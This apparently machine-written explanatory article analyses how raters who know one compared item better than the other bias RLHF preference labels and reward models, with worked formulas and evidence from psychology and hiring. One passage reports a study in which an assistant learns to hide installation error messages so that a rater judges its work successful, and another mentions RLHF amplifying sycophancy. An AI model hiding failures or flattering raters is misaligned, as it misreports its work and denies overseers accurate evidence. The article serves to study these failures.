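# Unequal Knowledge of Compared Items and Its Effect on Learned Preferences

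## What does it mean for a rater to know one item better than the other?

Developers train many AI systems on pairwise comparisons, in which a person, the rater, sees two outputs and marks the better one. The method works only as well as the rater can judge both. Knowledge asymmetry means that the rater knows the subject or method of one item better than that of the other. Suppose a nurse compares two explanations from a language model, one of how to care for a surgical wound and one of how a bridge carries its loads. She has dressed such wounds for years and would notice a wrong instruction, but she has no special knowledge of bridges. If she picks the wound-care explanation, it may be better, or she may have picked it only because she could check it, and the label in the dataset is the same either way.

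The nurse has two advantages with the wound-care text, familiarity and expertise, and a rater can have one without the other. Familiarity is prior contact with an item's subject, method or wording. Expertise is the ability to tell good work in a subject from bad. A patient whose wound needed a new dressing every day for a year is very familiar with wound care but may not have much expertise in it.

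### How a comparison ends up in a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward the outputs that a second model predicts people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each output a score. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model toward higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and for tasks with checkable answers, developers can train directly on the result of the check. Lambert argues that RLHF mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. In these areas, no automatic check can correct a rater.

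Nobody supplies the reward model with correct scores. The fitting procedure looks for scores whose differences predict the raters' choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which fitted reward models this way to short clips of simulated robots and Atari games, compares the method to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each label raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected one's. The procedure has no access to the rater's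 reasons, so if the nurse chose a text because she could follow it, whatever features made it easy for her can receive a higher score, and the last step of training then produces more of them.

Raters differ in care and skill, so a common extension of the formula multiplies the score difference by a rationality parameter, β, which represents how closely a rater's choices follow that difference. With a true difference of 1, a rater with β = 3 picks the better item 95 percent of the time, one with β = 0.5 does so 62 percent of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, object that a single β for each rater is too restrictive, since the same person may be reliable on some types of prompt and unreliable on others. They cite newer models that let β vary with the type of prompt. That would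 help with a nurse who judges wound care in some comparisons and bridges in others, but it does not settle what β should be when one item is about wound care and the other is about bridges.

### Subject, method and wording

Unequal knowledge can arise in a comparison in three ways. The most obvious is that the two items are about different subjects, as with the wound and the bridge. This kind of pairwise comparison is called a cross-subject comparison.

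The two items can also answer the same question by different methods. When a language model works out how many millilitres of a drug to draw up for a given dose, one answer may set up a proportion while the other multiplies through a chain of units until only millilitres remain. Both methods are sound, but a nurse who trained on proportions can spot a slip in the first answer at a glance and has to take the second partly on trust. A programmer is in the same position when she reads two solutions to one task, one in an idiom she uses daily and one in an idiom she has only seen in other people's code.

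The two items may also share a subject and method and differ only in language or style. One wound-care answer might use the plain phrases of a hospital ward while the other reads like a journal article, or one might be in the nurse's first language and the other in her third. She may have the expertise to judge both and still find one easier to read. (A related idea is typicality bias, a preference for text that is more probable under a language model when quality is equal.) Differences in subject, method and language often occur together. An explanation of bridge loads, for example, will probably contain methods and words that are as new to the nurse as the subject.

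A rater who knows little about either item will choose close to evenly, as the nurse would between two explanations of bridge loads, and a low β describes this well. Christiano and colleagues allow for something similar when they assume that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, however large the true difference. These errors favor neither item. If 55 of every 100 of these raters pick the better text, a developer who collects enough labels will still find out which one it is. Errors from unequal knowledge may not average out this way, because the rater's estimate of the unfamiliar item may move toward what they expect of an average one (shrinkage), or the familiar item may get a fixed advantage whatever its quality (a familiarity offset). If raters share the same bias, collecting more labels will not remove it.

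### What a shared prompt removes

In ordinary RLHF, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the nurse would never have to compare a text about wound care with one about a bridge. Both answers normally concern the same subject, which she knows equally well for each. Even a strong bias toward wound care doesn't distort these comparisons. If she gives every wound-care text an extra point, two answers worth 2 and 1 are scored 3 and 2. The difference is still 1, and she still prefers the better answer 73 percent of the time.

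*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to any reward function does not change the predicted choices between answers to the same prompt. It also does not change which language model is optimal under that reward in the standard form of RLHF training. A rater's attachment to a subject therefore cancels out, as long as it applies equally to every answer.

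Two answers to a shared prompt can still differ in method and wording. If the prompt is open, such as "teach me something useful", they can also differ in subject, with one about wound care and the other about bridges. The method did not originally include a shared starting point. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips that generally began from different states of the game or robot, which, they write, "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons". They let raters answer that they were unable to compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. But the clips lasted only one or two seconds and came from a single task, so raters could hardly know the subject of one better than that of the other.

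### The case for comparing across prompts

Some researchers want raters to compare answers to different prompts instead of answers to the same prompt. The main argument comes from Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. When one language model answers the same prompt twice, the two answers are often about equally good, and raters mislabel close calls more often than clear ones. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because a model does well on some prompts and badly on others. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected difference between two answers is at least as large across prompts as within one. They also prove that the expected share of correct labels is at least as high across prompts, for a wider class of symmetric, single-peaked distributions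 and for raters whose accuracy rises with the score difference at a diminishing rate. In their worked example, doubling the variance of the scores while the rater stays the same raises the share of correct labels from about 67.5 to 72.5 percent.

Sun and colleagues' notation has room for a rater who knows one of the two items better, but their assumptions exclude this case. Their annotator sees each answer's true value plus a personal error, which has its own value for each answer, so the nurse could have small errors on wound care and large ones on bridges. But they also assume that the difference between the two errors follows the same standard logistic distribution for every pair. That distribution is centered on zero, so she cannot favor wound care on average, and its spread is fixed, so she cannot be less certain about some pairs than about others. In the part of the argument that deals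 with different prompts, the chance of a correct label depends only on the size of the true difference and on one β for all pairs.

In the worked example, accuracy depends on the variance multiplied by the square of β, so doubling the variance does not improve accuracy if β falls by about 29 percent when the rater moves from two answers on one subject to two answers on different subjects. The experiments could not show whether people lose more or less than that, because the "annotators" were existing reward models with artificial noise. In those simulations, cross-prompt labels produced better reward models than same-prompt labels on two datasets and six language models. The gain was largest when the same-prompt pairs were close in quality, and shrank when each pair consisted of the best and the worst of ten answers. A follow-up, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), tested algorithms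 that choose which pairs to label, and found that cross-prompt pairs gave more improvement per label in most cases. The labels again came from reward models, which were not designed to know some subjects better than others.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) tested this task with people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared summaries of Reddit posts and answers to everyday requests, sometimes for the same prompt and sometimes for different ones. When the prompts differed, they judged which response served its own instruction better. On the summaries, agreement between raters fell from 69 percent with a shared prompt to 62 percent without one. On the everyday requests, it fell only from 70.1 to 68.8 percent. So people can do the task, though somewhat less consistently. One rater preferred a suggestion that an itchy dog might have dry skin to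 a reply that declined to give a chili recipe, because only the first answered its question, a judgment that requires no knowledge of dogs or cooking.

This evidence about knowledge asymmetry is indirect, because Bansal and colleagues did not measure what their raters knew about either subject, and most of the subjects were ones that anybody knows a little about. Agreement is also a poor way to detect a bias that raters share, since two nurses who both favor the wound-care text agree perfectly. Bansal and colleagues expect biased choices when two instructions are very dissimilar, and suggest pairing only similar ones. Their example compares a request for a fried rice recipe with one for help stealing a neighbor's wifi, which differ more in harmfulness than in how well a rater knows them.

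A second reason to want scores that compare across prompts is that developers use reward models to filter large datasets. A filter that keeps the best 30 percent of all responses has to rank a wound-care answer against a bridge answer, even if no rater has compared them. Same-prompt training doesn't determine how much a prompt adds to the scores of all its responses, and that amount no longer cancels when the prompts differ. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that a reward model that also learned the average rating of each prompt's responses selected a set rated 0.18 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than one that learned only from Bradley-Terry comparisons. Part of that gap came from other differences in training; leaving out the average ratings alone lowered the result by 0.06 points. *WildReward* (2026) describes another remedy, a reward model that learns from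 users' reactions on one common scale. Neither approach requires anyone to compare responses to different prompts. Both still rely on people's judgments of single responses, so if those people know some subjects much better than others, the unequal knowledge could still affect the scores.

### When is it an error to favor the familiar?

Whether the nurse makes a mistake depends on what the comparison is supposed to measure. If the target is correctness, or quality as a competent judge would see it, she errs whenever she prefers the wound-care text because she understands it. If the target is what this reader finds useful, she may not be making a mistake, because an explanation she can follow and act on is worth more to her than a better one she can't. Liu and colleagues count the choice of target among the central open questions of the field. A reward model could aim at the average preference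 of all raters, the preference of a subgroup or one person, or some robust compromise, and they ask under what conditions the data can identify any of these.

Developers' instructions to raters often mix the two targets. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI told labelers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Clear language counted as helpful, so a labeler who preferred a plain answer to a dense one was following the instructions. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outranked helpfulness. Helpfulness could come first only if one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes domain. By that standard, a nurse may prefer the dose calculation she finds clearer, but not if it contains an error she missed because she knows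 that method less well.

A text's usefulness to the rater does not fully justify her preference for it, because a text can feel useful and still be wrong. A wound-care explanation that contains a confident mistake serves the nurse badly even if she finds it easy to read. The rater is also seldom the eventual user. The reward model applies her preference to everyone who later asks a similar question, including the structural engineer who found the bridge text clearer. To show that a preference is an error, a researcher therefore has to state the target and find a measure of it that does not depend on the rater, such as the engineer's verdict on the bridge text or a count of the mistakes in each explanation.

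## Why does unequal knowledge shift a comparison and not just add noise?

Suppose the target is each text's true quality, meaning its quality as a competent judge would see it. The nurse's ignorance of bridges may only add noise to her choices. But if she fills the gap with an assumption about what such texts are usually like, her errors can all run in the same direction.

### Ignorance as noise

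Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, treat ignorance as noise. They let a rater's rationality parameter, β, vary from pair to pair. If v is an item's true quality, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(A,B)·(v_A − v_B))

β is high when both items fall within the rater's specialty. Some pairs have a low β for every rater because they lie outside everyone's specialty, and a wound-care text against a bridge text could be such a pair. (The experiments in the paper, which used simulated raters, were about which rater to ask.)

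If the nurse has a β of 0.3 for this pair and one text is better by a point, she picks the better text 57.4 percent of the time, while a rater with a β of 1 picks it 73.1 percent of the time. If the texts are equally good, she picks each half the time, whatever her β. If one is better, she picks it more often than the other for any positive β.

So a developer can overcome this kind of noise by collecting more labels. If 101 nurses with a β of 0.3 label the pair independently, the majority picks the better text about 93 percent of the time, and with 1,001 nurses it practically always does. Reward models also tolerate a lot of this noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 labels, of which 33.6 percent differed from what a noiseless rater would have chosen. The scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted, with a slightly looser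 fit, and the paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels once there are enough comparisons. But the noise in that experiment came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it was the kind that averages out.

### Ignorance as a pull toward the average

The noise model would be right if the nurse made up a quality at random for a bridge text she couldn't judge. It is more plausible that she assumes the text is about as good as such texts usually are, and adjusts a little for whatever she can make out. Let μ be the quality she expects of an average text, and ρ the item reliability, which measures how far her estimate follows the text's true quality:

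estimate = μ + ρ(v − μ)

Her estimate equals the true quality when ρ = 1 and is μ for every text when ρ = 0. This pull toward μ is called shrinkage.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose true qualities vary around μ with variance s², and the nurse's impression of a text is its true quality plus a random error with variance n². Her best estimate is then a weighted average of her impression and μ, with weight ρ = s²/(s² + n²) on the impression. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, a ρ of 0.9 means her impression is typically off by about a third of a point, and a ρ of 0.3 means it is typically off by about one and a half points.

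Suppose μ = 0 and β = 1, with ρ = 0.9 for the wound-care text and 0.3 for the bridge text, and ignore random error for now. If both texts have quality 1, the nurse's estimates are 0.9 and 0.3. The difference of 0.6 means she picks the wound-care text 64.6 percent of the time, although the two are equally good. If both have quality −1, her estimates are −0.9 and −0.3, and she picks the wound-care text only 35.4 percent of the time, because she can see that it is bad but is less able to tell that the bridge text is just as bad.

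She can also prefer the worse text. If the wound-care text has a quality of 1 and the bridge text a quality of 2, her estimates are 0.9 and 0.6, and she picks the wound-care text 57.4 percent of the time. With full knowledge of both subjects, she would pick it only 26.9 percent of the time. To get the same estimate as a good wound-care text, a bridge text has to exceed her expectations by three times as much, because her estimate reflects 0.9 of a wound-care text's quality and only 0.3 of a bridge text's.

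Some algebra separates the noise from the bias. The difference between the two estimates equals

(average of the two ρ) × (v_A − v_B) + (ρ_A − ρ_B) × (average quality of the pair − μ)

The term before the plus sign is the true difference times a number below 1, so it has the same effect as a lower β. The term after it is the bias. For the texts of quality 1 and 2, the first term is 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6 and the bias is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so the bias outweighs the first term and the sum is positive. If the nurse compares two bridge texts, both have the same ρ, so the bias is zero and ρ only scales the difference, as β does. The noise model therefore describes a rater well when she knows both items equally badly, but it fails when she knows one better than the other.

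If the noise model is changed to give each text its own β and multiply the text's quality by it, the predicted choice depends on where zero is on the quality scale. Two texts with qualities of 1 and 1 then produce a different choice from two with qualities of 101 and 101, so someone has to choose the zero point. Under shrinkage, zero is the quality that the rater expects.

Putting the random error back in changes these figures only slightly. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the 64.6 percent falls to about 64 percent and the 57.4 percent to about 57 percent.

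Nobody seems to have measured ρ for each item in a set of preference labels, so the evidence that raters shrink their estimates comes from other kinds of judgment. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, gave 82 participants 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and asked them to estimate their scores before they saw the answers. The average score was 8.86 on easy quizzes and 0.71 on hard ones, while the average estimates were 8.64 and 1.50. The gap between the estimates was therefore about 88 percent of the gap between the scores, as it would be with a ρ of 0.88. Scores so close to 0 and 10 leave more room for error on one side than on the other, which could account for some of this shrinkage. Moore and Healy's theory predicts that people shrink their estimates more when they know less, and Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, tested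 this on people's comparisons of themselves with others.

A rater doesn't have to know Bayes' rule for this to happen. Moore and Healy point out that it happens as long as people's estimates usually land between what they expected and what they have just seen. A comparison between two items is biased only if the estimate of the less familiar one also lands closer to the expectation.

The direction of the bias depends on μ, the rater's expectation, which may differ from the true average. If the nurse formed her expectations from the output of an older, weaker model, most of the texts she sees now are better than she expects, so her bias will mostly favor wound care. If she expects too much, it will mostly favor bridges.

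### A fixed advantage for the familiar text

Shrinkage alone gives familiar texts no overall advantage when good and bad pairs are equally common: the 64.6 and 35.4 percent in the example average exactly 50. A rater might also simply like familiar material better. The simplest model of this is a familiarity offset, δ, a number added to the estimate of the familiar item whatever its quality:

estimate of the familiar item = μ + ρ(v − μ) + δ

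With an offset of 0.4, the nurse picks the wound-care text 73.1 percent of the time when both texts have a quality of 1, and 45.0 percent of the time when both have a quality of −1. The average is now 59 percent. The table gives the share of choices for the wound-care text under each model.

| Quality of wound-care text | Quality of bridge text | Full knowledge | Noise (β = 0.3) | Shrinkage | Shrinkage and offset |
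|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| −1 | −1 | 50% | 50% | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| −1 | −2 | 73.1% | 57.4% | 42.6% | 52.5% |

An offset can come from expectations as well as from liking. Suppose the nurse expects bridge texts to be half a point worse than wound-care texts. When ρ is 0.3, that expectation has a weight of 70 percent in her estimate, so it alone lowers the bridge text's score by 0.35 points. A developer who sees only her labels could not tell this from a 0.35-point offset caused by liking.

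The distinction between shrinkage and an offset matters for any attempt at correction. Subtracting a fixed amount from every wound-care text removes an offset. But against pure shrinkage, subtracting 0.6 brings the two good texts to 50-50 and makes the error on the two bad ones worse, with the wound-care text's share falling from 35.4 to 23.1 percent. (Estimating an offset from real labels is a harder problem than subtracting a known one.)

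### What a reward model learns from these labels

Fitting a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse, turning win percentages into score differences. If the wound-care text wins 64.6 percent of the time against an equally good bridge text, the fitted model scores it 0.6 points higher. If it wins 57.4 percent of the time against a text that is one point better, the fitted model still scores it 0.3 points higher. Shrinkage and an offset together produce a win rate of 73.1 percent, the same rate fully informed raters would give a text that really was one point better.

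The nurse's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with her estimates in place of the true qualities, so a reward model can reproduce every percentage exactly, and a developer can't see the error in the fit. Testing the model on held-out labels from the same raters won't expose the error either, because the model will predict those labels as well as any model could.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. The rater forms a belief about the unseen part and compares the two items by their expected value under that belief. If what the rater sees depends on the system's behavior in a fixed way, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns those expected values, up to a constant, and trains the system toward whatever looks best to the rater. In one example, an assistant installs software and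 can hide error messages. If the rater takes a log without errors as a sign that all went well, the assistant learns to hide the error messages.

The incentive is similar here, though the match isn't exact, because the nurse sees every word of the bridge text and still can't tell how good it is. In the dose calculation, one prompt has two sound methods, and the nurse knows only one of them well. Because the prompt is the same, a preference for one method doesn't cancel the way a preference for a whole subject does. An answer of quality 1 is worth 0.9 to her by the familiar method and 0.3 by the other, so a language model that calculates well scores higher by using the method she knows. If the model calculates badly and its answer has quality −1, those values become −0.9 and −0.3, and it scores higher by using the method she can't check as well.

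Lang and colleagues also describe a case in which the problem disappears, though they call it unrealistic. If the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, their beliefs would be right on average, and so would the learned values. For the nurse, μ would always have to match the texts in front of her, even as training changes those texts.

Even a small shift in the labels can matter after training. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show how a shift from 50 to 53 percent produces a reward difference of 0.12 in the fit. Standard RLHF training then multiplies the odds of the favored answer by e^(Δr/λ), where Δr is the false difference in reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the nurse's difference of 0.6 and a λ of 0.5, the odds of the answer by the familiar method over the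 other are about 3.3 times what they would be without the bias. The paper is about raters under psychological strain and presents that bias as an untested hypothesis with illustrative numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for any consistent shift.

### Why more raters don't help

Suppose again that 1,001 nurses compare a wound-care text of quality 1 with a bridge text of quality 2. Under the noise model, 57.4 percent of their labels favor the better text, so the majority is practically always right. Under shrinkage, the same share favors the worse text, so the majority is practically always wrong, and adding nurses makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

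Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for judges who share some but not all of their bias. Each judgment in the model consists of the true quality, a lasting bias and fresh random noise. Averaging k judges reduces the bias that varies between judges as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)c) independent judges would, where c is the correlation between their biases. Twelve judges with similar training and a correlation of 0.9 reduce this bias only as much as 1.1 independent judges would, while their random noise falls to 29 percent of one judge's. Averaging does not reduce any bias that all judges have in common, however many there are.

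Having raters work independently doesn't reduce a bias they all share. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, the average shift in the labels is the same whether or not the raters' errors are correlated. Correlation is a separate problem because it makes the dataset effectively smaller. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their labels contain about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

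*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) has a related result about raters who favor answers that agree with the user. Even with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it, the direction of the learned shift depends on which answer raters tend to prefer when only one agrees with the user. If the same holds for familiarity, the direction depends on comparisons between a familiar and an unfamiliar item, and collecting more of these comparisons does not change which item raters tend to prefer.

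Including raters with different gaps in their knowledge helps reduce the shift. Suppose half of the raters are structural engineers, with a ρ of 0.9 for the bridge text and 0.3 for the wound-care text. When both texts have a quality of 1, the engineers' and nurses' leanings cancel, and the labels split 50-50. When the bridge text is better by a point, the engineers pick the wound-care text only 18.2 percent of the time, which lowers its share among all raters to 37.8 percent. The better text now wins, though by less than it should. This works only if the gaps favor different texts. Most people know more about cooking than about bridges, so a random sample of the public would still lean toward the cooking text.

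### Picking the best of many

Economists have studied how shrinkage affects hiring. In *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, Cornell and Welch (1996) assume that employers can judge applicants from their own group more accurately than applicants from other groups. They also assume that the groups are equally good on average, that everybody knows this, and that no employer prefers their own group. An employer who hires the most promising applicant from a large pool is still likely to choose someone who shares their background. Cornell and Welch call this screening discrimination, and expect it to persist where quality is important but hard to observe.

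Unequal knowledge shifts a comparison because shrinkage pulls the estimates of poorly known candidates closer together. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) uses a similar model, in which interviewers know some demographic groups better than others. The expected quality of the less familiar candidates varies less, so few of them look terrible or outstanding.

The effect can be strong in the nurse's case. Suppose she judges 1,000 wound-care texts and 1,000 bridge texts, and true quality in each set is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 67 texts in each set have a true quality above 1.5. Because her ρ is 0.9 for wound care and 0.3 for bridges, she rates 57 wound-care texts and 3 bridge texts above 1.5.

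The same thing happens when a developer filters a dataset by score. If the scores equal the nurse's estimates, a filter that keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of texts keeps 35 percent of the texts on wound care and 25 percent of the texts on bridges. A filter that keeps only the top 1 percent keeps almost nothing but texts on wound care. A filter that removes only the lowest-scoring 30 percent removes more texts on wound care than on bridges, because most of the texts she can recognize as bad are also about wound care.

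But if the nurse compares one random text from each set, she picks wound care half the time. Unequal precision alone doesn't lower the average estimate of the less familiar group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) surveys this literature, in which Aigner and Cain raised that objection to an early model by Edmund Phelps. Shrinkage favors the familiar items overall only if the rater is choosing from the top of a large pool or most of the items are better than the rater expects, whereas an offset can favor them without either condition.

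Hiring data can help distinguish a preference for one's own group from a better ability to judge it. An employer who prefers their own group sets a lower bar for it, which corresponds to an offset, so the people they hire from it should perform worse than their other hires. If the employer can only judge their own group better, hires from that group should perform better and vary less. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2023) tested these predictions on 48,755 new salespeople at a large American retailer, measuring performance by sales against targets. A new hire was 3.6 percentage points more likely to be of a given race if the manager was too. Among black and Hispanic managers and workers, same-race hires sold 2.1 points more on average, and the variance of their sales was only 82 percent of that of cross-race hires, which suggests unequal ability to judge. The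 differences were much smaller for white and black pairs, and Benson and colleagues think this is because several causes counteract one another.

The data are about job applicants, not texts, and cover only those the managers hired. Still, a developer could run a similar test on preference labels by having experts check the texts that raters chose. If the familiar ones turn out worse than the unfamiliar ones, an offset is the more likely cause.

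Labor markets also have a safeguard that a pool of similar raters lacks. An applicant whom one employer can't judge may find another who can, but a bridge text that only nurses compare never reaches a rater from another field who could judge it.

### Raters who trust a rough impression

All of this assumes that the nurse discounts her impression of the bridge text because she knows it is unreliable. But she may take it at face value, perhaps because the text is fluent and full of confident detail. With the errors that correspond to a ρ of 0.3, about one in ten bridge texts with a true quality of −1 will seem to her to be a 1 or better. A wound-care text of quality −1 would almost never seem that good to her. A rater who discounts her impressions would lower an impression of 1 to an estimate of 0.3.

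In a single comparison, a nurse's limited knowledge of bridges only adds noise. Her errors about bridge texts are large, but she is as likely to rate a text too low as too high, so many independent raters would still split 50-50 between two equally good texts. However, if the same confident detail impresses every nurse, they all make the same error about that text, and adding more nurses won't remove it. Some bad bridge texts will then get high scores and some good ones low scores, without any general preference for or against bridges.

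The shift changes direction when the rater picks only the best of many items. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a decision maker who takes noisy estimates at face value and selects the candidates with the highest ones. If the decision maker accepts fewer than half of the candidates, the group with the noisier estimates gets more than its share of places, because large errors put more of its members at the top. With the nurse's numbers, the filter's result is exactly reversed, and the top-rated 30 percent now contain 35 percent of the bridge texts and 25 percent of the wound-care texts.

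Arbuzov gives an extreme example from auctions. Ten bidders estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them. Nine make random errors, and the tenth knows the exact value. If each bids their own estimate, the tenth wins only when all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, if a rater compared ten equally good texts and understood one perfectly but the other nine poorly, she would almost never rank the one she understood perfectly as the best.

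The option that wins such a comparison is usually worse than its estimate. If three options are all worth zero, and a judge estimates each with an error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, recommend adjusting estimates by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the nurse's case, that means deliberately shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean.

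If the nurse deliberately shrinks her estimates, she gets better texts but the preference for wound care returns. When she keeps the best 30 percent at face value, their average true quality is 0.84. Shrinkage raises it to 0.88. Keeping the same share of each subject gives 0.87, in line with Emelianov and colleagues' proof that equal shares always improve on selection at face value. In this example, a developer who wants both subjects represented equally would lose only about 0.01 points of average quality compared with the best the nurse can do.

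## Do people judge things better because they are familiar or easy to process?

If raters have a familiarity offset, the nurse scores the wound-care text higher just because she knows the subject. Psychologists have studied effects of this kind for decades, mostly with nonsense words, faces, cities and brands. This evidence is indirect, because none of the participants were comparing AI outputs. But the researchers either controlled how often each person saw each item or asked which items the person recognized, and preference datasets usually lack this information.

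### Repeated exposure and liking

The mere exposure effect is an increase in liking that comes from repeated contact, without any reward or new information. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested it on 72 people with twelve invented words presented as Turkish. Each person first saw and pronounced ten of the words, each 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, but not the other two. Zajonc then told them that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, how good or bad each meaning was. The same word was frequent for some people and rare or new for others. All twelve words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them at most twice. The same was true of 11 out of 12 Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and of 9 out of 12 yearbook photographs, which they rated by how much they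 might like the man.

The effect of exposure looks more like an offset than like shrinkage. Seeing a word 25 times taught people nothing about its meaning, so it didn't make their estimates more reliable. Exposure also raised the ratings of both better-sounding and worse-sounding words.

But each additional exposure added less than the one before. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 exposure to 5 added about as much as going from 5 to 25. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words, which people had already seen perhaps a thousand times. If subjects of texts work the same way, one more wound-care text would add almost nothing to the nurse's liking of wound care, while her first few bridge texts could remove much of the gap between the two subjects.

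Zajonc also describes an experiment by Becknell, Wilson and Baird that used pairwise comparisons. Women saw slides of nonsense syllables between one and ten times, then chose between boxes of stockings branded with the syllables. They tended to prefer the box with the syllable they had seen more often.

In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that, on average, liking rises with exposure and then falls. This inverted U appeared for things people see but not for sounds. A rater who has read the same stock phrase in hundreds of answers may therefore like it less than a phrase she has seen only a few times.

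More recently, Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) failed to produce the effect in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults*. They hoped to help people settle into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents in advance. In four experiments with 92 to 96 people each, participants saw 24 faces up to seven times and then rated them along with 24 new ones. Repetition did not increase liking. In every experiment, the data were at least 16 times more likely if repetition had no effect than if it had one. Participants preferred younger faces to older ones, so the ratings were sensitive enough to show a difference.

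Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like one stranger's face more than another's. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports that they also mention the "decline effect", in which some published effects shrink or vanish as more data come in. Faces had also given Zajonc his least consistent result, so the failure is weak evidence about words or texts. Still, the meta-analysis relies on published articles, and if journals preferred positive results, its average is too high. Mere exposure could give a familiar text some advantage, but these studies do not show how large it would be.

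### Choosing the one you have heard of

People can also favor a familiar option because they infer something from having heard of it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, describe this as the recognition heuristic, in which someone who recognizes only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value on whatever they are judging. They asked 22 students in Chicago to choose the city with more inhabitants from pairs of large German cities, and to mark the cities they recognized. When students recognized only one city in a pair, they chose it 90 percent of the time on average, and every student did so at least 73 percent of the time.

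The students didn't have to like Munich to do this. They only had to notice that they had heard of it, and large cities are in the news more often than small ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure how good this inference is by its recognition validity:

recognition validity = R / (R + W)

Recognition validity is the share of pairs in which the recognized object has the higher value, counting only pairs with exactly one recognized object. For German cities, it was about 80 percent among Chicago students.

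When recognition is this good a guide, knowing less can help. Suppose a quiz covers every pair of 100 cities. A person who recognizes only one city in a pair picks it and is right 80 percent of the time. If they recognize both, they use what they know about the cities and are right 60 percent of the time. If they recognize neither, they guess. Someone who recognizes 50 of the cities will get 67.6 percent of the answers right, while someone who recognizes all 100 cannot use the heuristic and will get 60 percent.

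Goldstein and Gigerenzer found a small effect in this direction. Fifty-two American students got 71.4 percent right on German cities and 71.1 percent on American ones, although they knew far more about their own country. But if the recognition validity in the example were 50 percent, the person who recognizes half of the cities would get only 52.5 percent right.

### Is recognition a good guide to quality?

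Judging by recognition therefore works only when recognition correlates with the quantity being judged. People seem to take this partly into account. In a study by Pohl, recognizing a Swiss city was a good guide to its population, with a validity of 86 percent, but useless for its distance from the center of Switzerland, with a validity of 51 percent. People's answers agreed with the recognition heuristic 89 percent of the time for population and 54 percent of the time for distance. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* describes the same pattern across experiments, with people following recognition more where it is more valid.

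Consumers may infer a product's quality from recognizing its brand. *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* gives this example, with a warning that no such cue works in every domain. A big city gets into the newspapers and a good product may get talked about, so people come to recognize them. But a rater can't have already heard of an AI output, because a language model has just written it. She can only recognize its subject, method or wording.

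Recognizing a subject could be a weak clue to the quality of an answer about it. People tend to have heard of subjects that others write about a lot, and language models may answer better on those subjects because they learn from large amounts of text. If they do, a rater who prefers the answer about the subject she recognizes will be right more than half the time. This is a conjecture, and recognition would help only when the two answers are about different subjects.

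A rater learns even less from recognizing a method. A method may be widely taught because it works, but that doesn't make a language model less likely to make a mistake when applying it to a particular dose. The same is true of familiar wording, because a model can use the usual phrases of a hospital ward in a wrong instruction as easily as in a right one.

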